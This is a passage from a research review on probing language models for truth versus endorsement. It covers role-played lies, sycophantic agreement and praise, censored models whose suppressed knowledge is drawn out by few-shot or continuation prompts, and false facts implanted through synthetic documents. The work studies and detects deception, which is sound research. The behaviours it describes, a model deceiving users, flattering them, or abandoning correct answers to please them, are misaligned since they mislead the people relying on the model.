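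The new data account for only part of that score. The researchers started from an older probe, trained on bare statements and applied to their final token, which scored 0.607 under the shared prompt. Applying it to the token that marks the end of the reply instead raised the score to 0.898. Chat formatting changed it slightly, to 0.885, and the questions with forced wrong answers raised it to about 0.976. On Llama, the choice of token therefore mattered more than removing the confounds. On Gemma 4, the new data mattered far more. The version without them scored 0.215, compared with 0.988 for the new probe.

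Scores on the three test sets are also poor predictors of which probes will fail on the characters. On Llama, the probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt had the worst compliance score, 0.032, but scored 0.901 under the shared persona prompt. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 for likelihood, 1.000 for persona belief and 0.990 for compliance, but only 0.171 under the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that there are probably other, unidentified confounds.

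One possible explanation is sincerity from the character's point of view. A flat-earther who has just said that the Earth is round would have reason to answer yes to "Did you lie?", while one who has just said that it is flat would answer no. A probe that reads the reply to that question would then rank the responses backwards. The Nora prompts might not produce this effect, because they leave the model free to disagree with her. A simple check would be to compare the model's written answers to "Did you lie?" under the two kinds of prompt.

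### Whose belief a probe should follow

If the "Did you lie?" probe does classify responses from the character's point of view, it is wrong only by the researchers' definition. Von Klinski and colleagues count a response as a lie when it contradicts the assistant's default belief, even if it fits the character perfectly. Their reason is safety, since a user who reads a false answer about medicine sees the same content whether the model is deceiving or performing. That is a good reason to want such a detector, but it isn't evidence that the model believes the assistant's view while it plays someone else.

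Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, raise the opposite possibility, that a prompt giving the model a new identity might change its beliefs. Its statements in character would then not be deceptive. Researchers often establish what a model believes in one context and assume that it believes the same in another, which would be a mistake in such cases.

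The new probe can usually still recover the assistant's answer while the model is in character. The character's answer may also be present, since earlier work suggests that a model can represent both. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used short stories in which the main character may be mistaken. Linear probes could recover both what the character believed and what an all-knowing observer would believe, though the observer's view was generally easier to recover.

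The anti-factual dataset can't separate these two signals, because the character's answer is always the opposite of the true one, as on the rival trials in Jayabahu's game. A researcher would need to add questions on which the character and the assistant agree, such as asking the flat-earther whether Paris is in France. Sturgeon and colleagues' four categories already have this structure.

Fictional characters make the choice of label harder. On Llama under the shared prompt, the new probe had an AUROC of 1.000 for the conspiracy theorist but 0.892 for the Harry Potter wizard. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for the wizard was 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models were trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real one.

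The labels also depend on a convention about fiction. One of the wizard's questions is whether a winged horse is a living animal, and the dataset labels "yes" as false. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* labels "Peter Pan can fly" as true, as a fictional truth. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) puts fictional statements in a third category, neither true nor false. A probe could look accurate under one convention and inaccurate under another without any change in the model.

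The same problem is harder to solve for moral sentences. A researcher could sample the assistant's default stance on "Stealing is wrong" and then have the model play a thief who disagrees. This would only compare what the assistant endorses with what the thief endorses, so it could not show whether a probe follows moral truth.

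## Agreement with a user, praise, and truths of five kinds

A persona gives a language model somebody else's views to express, but in ordinary conversation the competing view usually comes from the user. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it goes along with a user's mistake or flatters the user. A model can do one without the other, for example by praising a user while correcting them. Agreement is also easy to vary independently of truth, because a user can be right or wrong about any fact.

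### Replies that vary in truth, agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) built a crossed dataset from simple facts and sums such as 18 − 12. If the model repeats a user's answer of 6, that is genuine agreement, and if it repeats a user's answer of 5, that is sycophantic agreement. The model can also disagree correctly, by answering 6 to a user who says 5, or incorrectly, by answering 5 to a user who says 6. The researchers wrote these replies with and without praise such as "That was such an insightful question", so praise varies independently of truth and agreement.

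A model might also agree with a mistake because it can't answer the question correctly. To exclude such cases, the researchers first gave the model each question without any user opinion. They kept the question only if the right answer was at least about 2.7 times as probable as the most probable alternative and appeared in at least 80% of 50 samples.

The direction for each behaviour is the difference between the mean activation for replies that show the behaviour and the mean for all other replies, with activations taken from the end of the reply. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions separated the two kinds of agreement only moderately in layers 5 to 15, with AUROCs of about 0.6 to 0.8, but the AUROCs were above 0.97 between layers 20 and 30. Praise was detectable by layer 8.

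The directions develop in the same way across layers. For each behaviour, the researchers took the main direction shared across nine datasets. In layers 2 to 10, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.07, which rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with cosines below 0.2 at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

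### Steering each behaviour

Without steering, Qwen3-30B answered nearly every question correctly, so it agreed with users when they were right and almost never when they were wrong. Users were right half the time. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered the model towards sycophantic agreement, away from genuine agreement, or towards praise, and measured how each intervention changed all three behaviours.

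Averaged over layers, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points and the rates of the other two behaviours by at most 1.0. Steering away from genuine agreement changed it by an average of 8.7 points and the others by at most 0.4. For praise, the corresponding averages were 9.3 and 0.4. Steering was less selective in Llama-3.1-8B, where changing praise by 38.8 points also changed another behaviour by 7.9.

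The effects were weaker on TruthfulQA questions, where the researchers didn't check what the model knew. The model initially agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of replies. A strong push away from sycophantic agreement lowered this to 45.3% and barely changed genuine agreement, which went from 6.2% to 6.0%.

The finding that praise is independent rests on a somewhat artificial measurement. The researchers had the model complete "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier judged whether the result was flattering. The agreement rates come from answers to questions, so a change in how the model assesses the user might show up in one task and not in the other.

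### Agreement plus truth may be enough

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the three behaviours separately. But the results for the two kinds of agreement could arise without a special signal for sycophancy. Suppose the model adds a truth signal along u to an agreement signal along v, much as the earlier worked example added truth to approval. Let u and v be perpendicular, and let the agreement signal be k times as strong as the truth signal.

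If the four combinations are equally common, difference of means gives a genuine-agreement direction proportional to kv + u and a sycophantic-agreement direction proportional to kv − u. The cosine between them is

(k² − 1) / (k² + 1).

A cosine of 0.99 means agreement is about 14 times as strong as truth, and a cosine of 0.07 means they are almost equally strong. The directions could therefore separate because a truth signal grows in the middle layers, while the way the model represents agreement stays the same.

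The same two signals could explain the selective steering. Adding kv − u pushes the model towards agreement and away from truth. When the user is wrong, both pushes favour the user's answer, so sycophantic agreement rises, but when the user is right, they oppose each other and genuine agreement hardly changes. Subtracting kv + u pushes the model away from the user's answer when the user is right, but has little effect when the user is wrong.

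This reading makes the study more useful for the question of truth and endorsement. A signal for agreement alone couldn't separate replies that all agree with the user, so something in the activations also varies with truth. But the researchers kept only questions that the model answers correctly by itself, so the true reply is also the model's preferred answer and was far more probable without the user's opinion. The direction u could represent truth, the model's preference, or that earlier probability.

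*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also reports separate signals. It finds that one group of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carries the user's opinion, while another group, in later layers, retrieves the answer.

### Why all praise counts as sycophantic

Vennemeyer and colleagues treat all praise in their data as sycophantic, whether or not the user is right. They can tell whether agreement is genuine by checking the arithmetic, but they have no comparable test for praise. They therefore made the praise deliberately excessive and introduced the user as a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology, who could not deserve to be called brilliant for working out 18 − 12.

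The replies without praise include neutral remarks such as "perfectly adequate", and some of the praise contains negative words, as in "terribly effective". The direction is therefore unlikely to represent only pleasant words. But it represents flattery in a setting where flattery is absurd, which is narrower than approval of a person.

In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) later dropped the assumption that all praise is excessive. They estimate how much praise a contribution warrants from its quality minus the quality expected from that person. A five-year-old who solves an easy sum can deserve enthusiasm that an engineer wouldn't deserve for the same sum. Praise counts as sycophantic only to the extent that it exceeds the warranted amount.

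By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of its replies about moral reasoning but in only 0.3% of its replies about chemistry, and GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of its replies about moral reasoning. So although praise and agreement have separate directions in constructed data, praise and moral content are correlated in ordinary conversations. A probe trained on those conversations could mix praise with moral content, just as a probe trained on unbalanced data mixes truth with approval. People also differ on what counts as excessive praise. Two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with the researchers' labels, with an average kappa of 0.454, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

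### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

If u is an ordinary truth direction, a probe trained on plain facts should also detect sycophantic agreement. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests this with the datasets in the table.

| Set | Counts as true or honest | Counts as false or a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
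| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | A verdict that people generally accept | The opposite verdict |
| Sycophantic lying | The model keeps its original answer, which the user also prefers | The model gives up its original answer for the one the user prefers |
| Expectation-inverted | A false statement from a character who is meant to be dishonest | A true statement from the same character |

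The first four sets contain about 1,200 statements each, which the researchers generated with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and filtered by hand. Some false versions add "not", while others change a number or substitute a wrong name. The ethical set has 4,000 items from ETHICS. The main model is Llama 3.3 70B, and the probes are logistic regressions on layer 33 activations averaged over the reply's tokens.

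For the sycophantic lies, the researchers first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. They then repeated each question with a biography of an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who is confident of a particular answer. In one half of each pair, the expert prefers the model's original answer and the model keeps it. In the other half, the expert prefers a different answer and the model switches. The model agrees with the user in both halves, so a detector of agreement could not tell them apart. The contrast is the same as between genuine and sycophantic agreement, except that the label depends on the model's original answer instead of the correct one.

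The expectation-inverted prompts begin with "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." The user therefore expects false statements, and the researchers label a true one a lie because it violates that expectation.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out items from its own set. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four. On the two sets of lies, they scored only about 0.55.

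### What the near-chance scores mean

The labels in the expectation-inverted set are the reverse of the facts, so a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 there, and one that tracked obedience would have an AUROC near 1. The ordinary truth probes scored near 0.55, so they probably pick up some of both. The probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five truth sets, which means it had partly learned to favour false statements. A complete reversal would have given a score close to 0.

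In the sycophancy test, the model may have changed its mind instead of lying. It switched to the user's answer on only 8.5% of questions, and less often when it was confident or its original answer was right. The main tests required the model to give its original answer a probability above 0.5. A model that gives its answer a probability of 0.55 may have good reason to reconsider when a professor of the subject confidently prefers another. If it changes its mind, the new answer isn't a lie, and a probe that tracks belief shouldn't flag it. The researchers got similar scores with pairs in which the original answer was correct, but an expert can also persuade a model to abandon a correct answer.

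Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, likewise found limited overlap between their sycophancy direction and earlier truth directions. They think factual accuracy and resistance to the user depend on related but distinct mechanisms.

Pandey (2026) disagrees in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*. Pandey compared prompts in which a user gives a right or a wrong answer to a trivia question, and found that largely the same attention heads respond to the user's error and to false statements in general. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts went from 69% to 70%. Probes trained to detect a user's error also detected false statements, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth.

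Pandey suggests that the earlier probes failed because fully trained probes pick up details of a single task, whereas a difference of means keeps the part that tasks share. But the AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 come from logistic regression on the full activations, the kind of probe that failed in the *Spectrum* study. A more likely reason is that the two studies measure different things. Pandey reads the end of the prompt, before the model has replied, and tests whether the activation marks the user's claim as wrong. The *Spectrum* study tests whether the model's own reply looks false. A model could represent the user's claim as wrong and still produce a reply whose activations resemble those of an honest answer.

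Two of Pandey's other results are compatible with the shared signal being partly endorsement. One end of the shared direction in Gemma promotes words such as "none" and "nothing", and the other promotes "yup" and "agreed", which Pandey describes as an axis from rejection to endorsement. Pandey also broke activations into many simpler features. In Llama-3.1-8B, 41 of the 100 features most involved in sycophancy were also among the 100 most involved in factual lying. Judging whether film reviews were positive shared 24 features with sycophancy and 32 with lying, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The common signal therefore seems to be partly a general response to evaluating things.

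### Training on everything at once

*Spectrum* also trained one probe on all its domains together, and this probe performed about as well on each domain as the best specialised probe. The paper concludes that a general truth direction exists but that training on a single domain fails to find it.

The direction exists, but it is better described as tracking whether a reply is what the prompt calls for than as tracking truth. A direction that tracked literal truth could not do well on every set, because the expectation-inverted set labels true statements as lies. In most of the truth sets, the prompt asks for a fact, so the true statement is the obedient reply, while in the inverted set the false statement is. These labels push a probe towards tracking obedience. Von Klinski and colleagues also added prompts that demand falsehoods, but they kept the labels tied to the facts, which pushes a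 probe away from obedience.

Obedience doesn't account for the sycophantic lies, though, since neither reply disobeys the user. The joint probe may combine several signals that are separate in the model. Its high scores come from new items in domains it was trained on, so they don't show that it would detect an unfamiliar kind of lie.

### Base and chat models

Sycophantic lies look more like ordinary falsehoods in base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, than in chat models. For this comparison, the researchers left out the ethical set and trained probes on the other four kinds of truth. The AUROC on sycophantic lies was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed a similar change, but only with stronger regularization (a penalty on large weights in the probe).

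The researchers suggest that this change in geometry could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. Pandey's results show that a model can become much less sycophantic while its sycophancy and truth directions stay about as close as before. After Pandey trained Mistral-7B on pairs of replies to prefer correcting a mistaken user, its rate of sycophancy fell from 28% to 2%, but the AUROC for transfer from sycophancy to lying barely moved, from 0.844 to 0.836. The two experiments measure transfer in different ways, so they don't directly contradict each other.

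### A cosine that ignores unused dimensions

*Spectrum* compares its probes using r, the covariance-weighted cosine from the discussion of the Valence-Assent Axis. Here, r measures how closely a probe's direction matches a reference direction trained on the test dataset, giving more weight to dimensions along which the test activations vary more.

An example with two dimensions shows why the weighting matters. Let w = (1, 3) and w′ = (1, −3) be the directions of two probes. Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem almost opposed. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them. The weighted cosine is then (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The two probes would score most items similarly, because the activations vary little along the second dimension, where the weights have opposite signs.

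Real activations have thousands of such dimensions. Probes trained on definitional truths had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truths, while probes trained on sycophantic lies had an AUROC of 0.60 on definitional truths. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, so it couldn't be used to distinguish good transfer from bad.

In a later mathematical analysis, Ying and colleagues explain why the weighted cosine predicts transfer so well. Let s be the distance between the averages of the two classes along the probe's direction, in units of the standard deviation within a class. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the classes are equally large and the best possible direction separates them very widely, then

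AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and r ≈ s/√(4 + s²),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. At s = 0 the AUROC is 0.5 and r is 0. At s = 1 they are 0.76 and 0.45, and at s = 2 they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten at about the same rate, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

The weighted cosine is therefore almost a restatement of the transfer score. It needs labelled data from the new domain, and anyone with that data can test the probe directly. When the reference direction is a difference of means, it accounts for 79% of the variation in AUROC instead of 98%. The close fit supports the measure, but it adds no independent evidence that two domains share a concept of truth.

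### Erasing one kind of truth, then steering

Probes can transfer between domains even if each domain also has truth signals of its own. *Spectrum* looked for these signals by erasing the information that linear probes use for one kind of truth, then training new probes on what was left. Accuracy on the erased kind fell to chance, but probes for the other kinds remained perfect on their own sets. A probe might now work on some of the other domains and fail completely on the rest. A model fitted to all these scores gave most weight to directions shared by three to six domains, such as one common to ethical, definitional and logical truth.

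In a second procedure, the researchers repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction, starting with probes for all domains together and ending with probes for a single domain. The directions found last, which they call domain-specific truth directions, mostly classified their own domain well and the others at close to chance. However, directions that tracked a quirk of the dataset would give the same results. For example, if Gemini tended to use certain words in false definitions, a probe could use those words to classify definitions and nothing else.

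Steering gives some evidence against that explanation. The researchers added 14 domain-specific directions and one general direction, one at a time, to the activations of Llama-8B at layer 15. They measured the effect on 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer a⁺ and a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name. The measure is the change in

log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻).

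The domain-specific directions made the correct answer about 5% more likely, on average, relative to the wrong one, while the general direction made it about 7% less likely. A quirk of wording in one dataset would be unlikely to help with unrelated questions. But the effects are small, and they mostly strengthened answers that the model already favoured. The helpful directions lowered the probability of the wrong answer, whereas the general direction raised the probability of both answers but raised that of the wrong answer more.

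The researchers note that the questions test factual knowledge and suggest that the general direction may have failed because it mixed in sycophancy, whose own direction did even more harm. They also suggest that the general direction could be a combination that a probe can find but the model doesn't use. In that case, it would help with monitoring but wouldn't meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that the model use it.

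### What the ethical set can show

Given the labels, the good transfer between factual and ethical items is not enough to conclude that the model treats moral claims as true or false in the same way as factual ones.

The study describes its true ethical items as behaviours that people generally recognise as ethical, such as "I told the jury the correct information". On that description, truth means the same as approval. In the prompts, though, the user describes an action and the assistant answers "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". The natural label for such an item is whether the answer matches the verdict in ETHICS, as in the table.

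| Action | Verdict | Label | Do people approve of the action? | Do people accept the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I told the jury the correct information | This is not wrong | True | Yes | Yes |
| I told the jury the correct information | This is wrong | False | Yes | No |
| I told the jury a lie | This is wrong | True | No | Yes |
| I told the jury a lie | This is not wrong | False | No | No |

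With all four combinations, approval of the action no longer predicts the label. Acceptance of the verdict still predicts the label perfectly, because the ETHICS labels record what people accept. Acceptance also matches the label in the factual sets, since nearly everyone accepts that Paris is the capital of France. A probe that detected only what people accept would therefore transfer between facts and ethics in both directions, as would a probe that detected the reply one would expect from an assistant.

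In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) use 240 scenarios from the same part of ETHICS but decline to treat the labels as ground truth. They measure how often a model changes its verdict when a user disagrees. For arithmetic, they also record whether the change was for the better. One model recalculated and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without recalculating. For the moral scenarios, they report only whether the verdict changed.

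### Items that would break the tie

Some moral sentences, such as those that state what follows from a principle, are true or false regardless of anyone's moral authority. In the next table, a sentence counts as true if its second half follows from its first.

| | People like the conclusion | People dislike the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| True | If lying is always wrong, it is wrong to lie to a customer | If lying is always wrong, it is wrong to lie to a murderer to save his victim |
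| False | If lying is always wrong, it is fine to lie to a murderer to save his victim | If lying is always wrong, it is fine to lie to a customer |

A probe trained on facts could be tested on the true sentence with the unwelcome conclusion and the false sentence with the welcome one. If it ranked the false sentence higher, it would be tracking approval of the conclusion. If it ranked the true sentence higher, it would be tracking the logic, but that wouldn't show a moral belief. Someone can accept what a principle implies without accepting the principle, and careful readers would endorse the true sentences anyway.

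A second kind of item could distinguish public opinion from the model's own answers. For example, a survey might find that most people in a country consider divorce wrong, while the model answers "not wrong" in all 50 samples. A researcher could collect many such disagreements, in both directions, and see whether a probe trained on facts matches the survey or the model. If it matched the survey, the probe would be detecting a record of what people accept, but public opinion alone could not explain the transfer if it matched the model.

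This would work only if the model's verdict were stable, and repeated sampling is not enough to establish that. Huang and Zhang selected scenarios on which a model gave the same verdict in all 21 samples. Claude Sonnet 5 still changed its verdict on these scenarios 17.5 percentage points more often when a user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion than when no opinion was given. A researcher should therefore also check that the verdict stays the same when a user disagrees. Even then, the verdict could be something the model has learned to say, so a probe that matched it would not thereby be shown to have found a moral belief.

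## Falsehoods that models are trained to endorse

Role-played falsehoods and concessions to a mistaken user depend on the prompt, but training can also make a model endorse a falsehood under ordinary prompts. Chinese developers, for example, train their models to give the official account of politically sensitive events. This training discourages a model from stating the truth that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and the model may instead state the falsehood that the protests ended peacefully. These models therefore supply true but disapproved statements and false but endorsed ones, which most datasets lack.

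### What a censored model knows

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The researchers chose 12 topics, including the Tiananmen Square protests, Tibet, COVID and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each topic, and Qwen3-32B answered every question five times. Another model scored the answers from 0 (false) to 100 (correct), with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept 100 questions with low average scores, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 to test them. Because refusals scored 50, this procedure favours questions the model answers falsely over those it refuses.

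It could also favour questions the model can't answer. To rule that out, the researchers looked for correct answers from the same model. They compiled more than 1,500 facts from the answers of GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship, and had another model check them. They then sampled ten answers per question from each Qwen model and counted a fact as mentioned if the model stated it more often than contradicted it.

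Qwen3-32B mentioned 68.8% of the facts without any special treatment. Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned only 26.5%, but this rose to 73.2% after the researchers fine-tuned it on general examples of honesty. Those examples had nothing to do with the censored topics, so they can't have taught the model the facts. Some of the facts are also too specific to guess, such as that Charter 08, a Chinese manifesto for democracy, took inspiration from Czechoslovakia's Charter 77.

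Simpler methods also worked. Starting the prompt with 16 unrelated questions and their correct answers raised the share of facts in a single Qwen3-32B answer from 44.9% to 72.3%. For DeepSeek-R1, a much larger Chinese model, the same method raised an overall accuracy score from 15.3 to 76.9 out of 100. Random chat examples also helped, so the censorship may weaken whenever earlier conversation fills the prompt.

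A third method dropped the chat format and had the model continue a document in which a "Chinese AI" gives an evasive answer and an "Unbiased AI" gives a better one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 82.6 with this method. The score is weaker evidence of belief, because a model could predict what an unbiased speaker would say without treating it as true. The fine-tuning and the example questions give stronger evidence because the model still answers as the ordinary assistant.

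### Probes on censored answers

Casademunt and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on 306 pairs of short conversations. In each pair, the user tells the model to be accurate in one conversation and inaccurate in the other. The reply is the same in both, for example that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, so the probe can distinguish the conversations only by the instruction, not by whether the reply is true.

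The table compares this probe with two prompted classifiers on the censored models' answers. Balanced accuracy averages the share of untruthful answers a method flags and the share of truthful answers it does not flag.

| Method | Model that wrote the answers | Untruthful answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Qwen3-32B | 85.7% | 43.0% | 71.3% |
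| Probe | Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.7% | 3.2% | 82.7% |
| The same model judges the answer | Qwen3-32B | 80.9% | 8.3% | 86.3% |
| The same model judges the answer | Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.5% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini judges the answer | Qwen3-32B | 89.8% | 6.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini judges the answer | Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.1% | 6.5% | 96.3% |

The researchers take the probes' transfer as further evidence that censored models represent whether their statements are true. But the same probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on answers to the ten tuning questions. On TruthfulQA, they scored 0.606 and 0.527, so they barely separated correct answers from common misconceptions. A probe that detects some censored falsehoods but few ordinary ones may be detecting an evasive or dishonest way of answering.

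The models' own judgments are better evidence that they have the facts. In the test of those judgments, the prompt presented the answer as another model's work. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B directly whether its last response contained inaccuracies worked much less well. It reported errors in 51.6% of its truthful answers and only 20.5% of its untruthful ones.

Probes with more varied training data did far better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained the probes in *Telling FIBS* on 163,016 transcripts. Most of these transcripts contain the information needed to tell what is true. For example, an assistant might report that a test passed after a log showed that it failed. The researchers applied the probes, without retraining, to answers to Casademunt and colleagues' 90 questions. They added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the probe's score for the reply "No" from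 its score for "Yes".

All four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model with 9 billion or more parameters. These included four Qwen3.5 models and Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, the AUROCs were between 0.61 and 0.80, perhaps because such a small model has not learned many of the facts.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. When the researchers set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of honest training transcripts, the two most complex probes flagged all of Kimi K3's deceptive answers, but the simplest flagged only 17%.

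These AUROCs also come from the clearest cases. A judge model rated how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood, and the researchers kept only answers rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100. This excluded 81% to 92% of the answers each model gave after refusals were dropped. The honest answers came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so the honest and deceptive answers often concerned different subjects.

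Subtracting the "No" score from the "Yes" score cancels anything that shifts both scores equally, so a simple topic signal shouldn't explain the results. But the topic could still affect the difference between the scores, for example if anything a model writes about Tiananmen lowers its "Yes" score relative to its "No" score. Comparing true answers only with false answers to the same question would rule this out.

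### Which kind of endorsement the censored answers rule out

A probe that tracked what the developer had trained the assistant to endorse would rank the official falsehoods above the truth, so its AUROC for truth would be close to 0. The results of Hollinsworth and colleagues are strong evidence against trained endorsement as the explanation, at least for the clear cases they kept.

They don't rule out that the probe tracks endorsement by the people who wrote most of the model's training text. If most of those writers accept that soldiers killed protesters in 1989, a probe for what is widely accepted would also rank the true answers higher. The model might have learned this consensus first and the official account later.

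The labels raise a similar problem, because uncensored American models supplied or checked them. Many of Casademunt and colleagues' facts are matters of record, such as Liu Xiaobo's role in drafting Charter 08. Others are closer to judgments. One is that the lack of a transparent investigation deepened public suspicion after a 2019 police operation in a Hong Kong metro station. A probe could match that label by following a common interpretation of events.

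Fixed sentences would make these tests easier to interpret because they avoid the differences in length and tone found in free-form answers. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) gives 31 sensitive facts, each with false alternatives that a censored model would be expected to rate as more likely. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a true sentence about the use of troops at Tiananmen had a log-probability margin of +17.96 over the false ones. For a true sentence about censorship of the massacre, the margin was −17.56, so truth and likelihood conflict only in the second item. A collection with both kinds of item could show whether a probe follows truth or likelihood.

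### Training a model on false documents

Censorship training seems to change a model's answers more than its knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to change the knowledge itself. In their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as established fact. The researchers then train the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

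They used 24 false facts, usually implanting one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible events set after the model's training cutoff. The most extreme, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science. For comparison, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the most effective one.

The first tests measured whether the model used the false fact in other tasks. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Both prompted and document-trained models usually reasoned from the false fact.

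Prompted models often abandoned the false claim when the researchers challenged them, while document-trained models usually kept it unless it was blatantly false. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns.

### Why an ordinary truth probe misses the difference

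Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They counted a false fact as implanted if the probe scored the false answer as true and the correct answer as false. Both methods usually passed this test, except on the most implausible facts.

The probe's output reversed both for prompted models, which dropped the claim when challenged, and for document-trained models, which mostly kept it. The probe therefore can't distinguish a deep change from a shallow one. This fits the earlier evidence that a probe's output can follow premises in the prompt.

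A stricter test is to train an adversarial probe to find any direction that still separates implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The implanted true facts keep the probe from succeeding just by recognising facts that came from synthetic documents.

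The adversarial probe detected most of the false facts, including those the researchers supplied by prompt. Among the document-trained facts, it missed every event from after the training cut-off and three of the five false events from before it. For the facts it missed, the activations contained no linear sign of falsehood that generalized across subjects.

When an adversarial probe detects a fact, the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve it. The researchers found that the probe responded to features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have detected traces of that style. Its detections can therefore reflect an unusual source rather than disbelief, just as an ordinary probe can register compliance as belief.

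If a model actually believes that cakes bake at 450°F, a probe for its beliefs should score that statement as true. Implanted facts can therefore separate what a model believes from what is true. Censored answers are useful for comparing a model's beliefs with what it asserts.

### How often a model adopts a fact from its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show that the effect of a prompt can be shallow. They placed false facts in a labelled field of the system prompt and asked Qwen3-8B questions about them. On one set of 80 facts, the model followed the false fact in 30% of its responses, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. In most of the other responses that followed the false fact, the model openly reported what the prompt contained.

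They then trained one model on documents about many different facts, each document preceded by its fact in the labelled field. They wanted the model to adopt any new fact placed there. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the original model followed the fact without citing the prompt 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model still gave up facts more easily under pressure than models trained on documents about a single fact.

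Sutradhar and Roger also looked for internal signs of disbelief. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words an activation in the middle of the model would promote at the output, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. This signal was well above normal when the original model processed a false fact from the prompt. In the trained model, it was about as low as for true facts. The low signal is some evidence that the trained model accepts the false facts, but the model could represent falsehood in a way the lens doesn't detect.

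Slocum and colleagues trained a model to pretend, using chats in which the system prompt called a set of facts false and told the model to act as if they were true. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer endorsed the facts. By contrast, starting each training document with a warning that its content was false hardly reduced belief in the more plausible facts.

Training can therefore lead a model to endorse a falsehood only within a role, or it can change the model in a way that persists outside that role. Censorship looks closer to the first, since a few unrelated examples can substantially weaken it. But nobody has run the same full set of tests on both kinds of model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

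### Reward models trained on truth

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) also found an overlap between truth and approval. It studied reward models, which give a reply a numerical score that developers can use to train a language model. Reward models trained to prefer true statements also came to prefer one side in politics.

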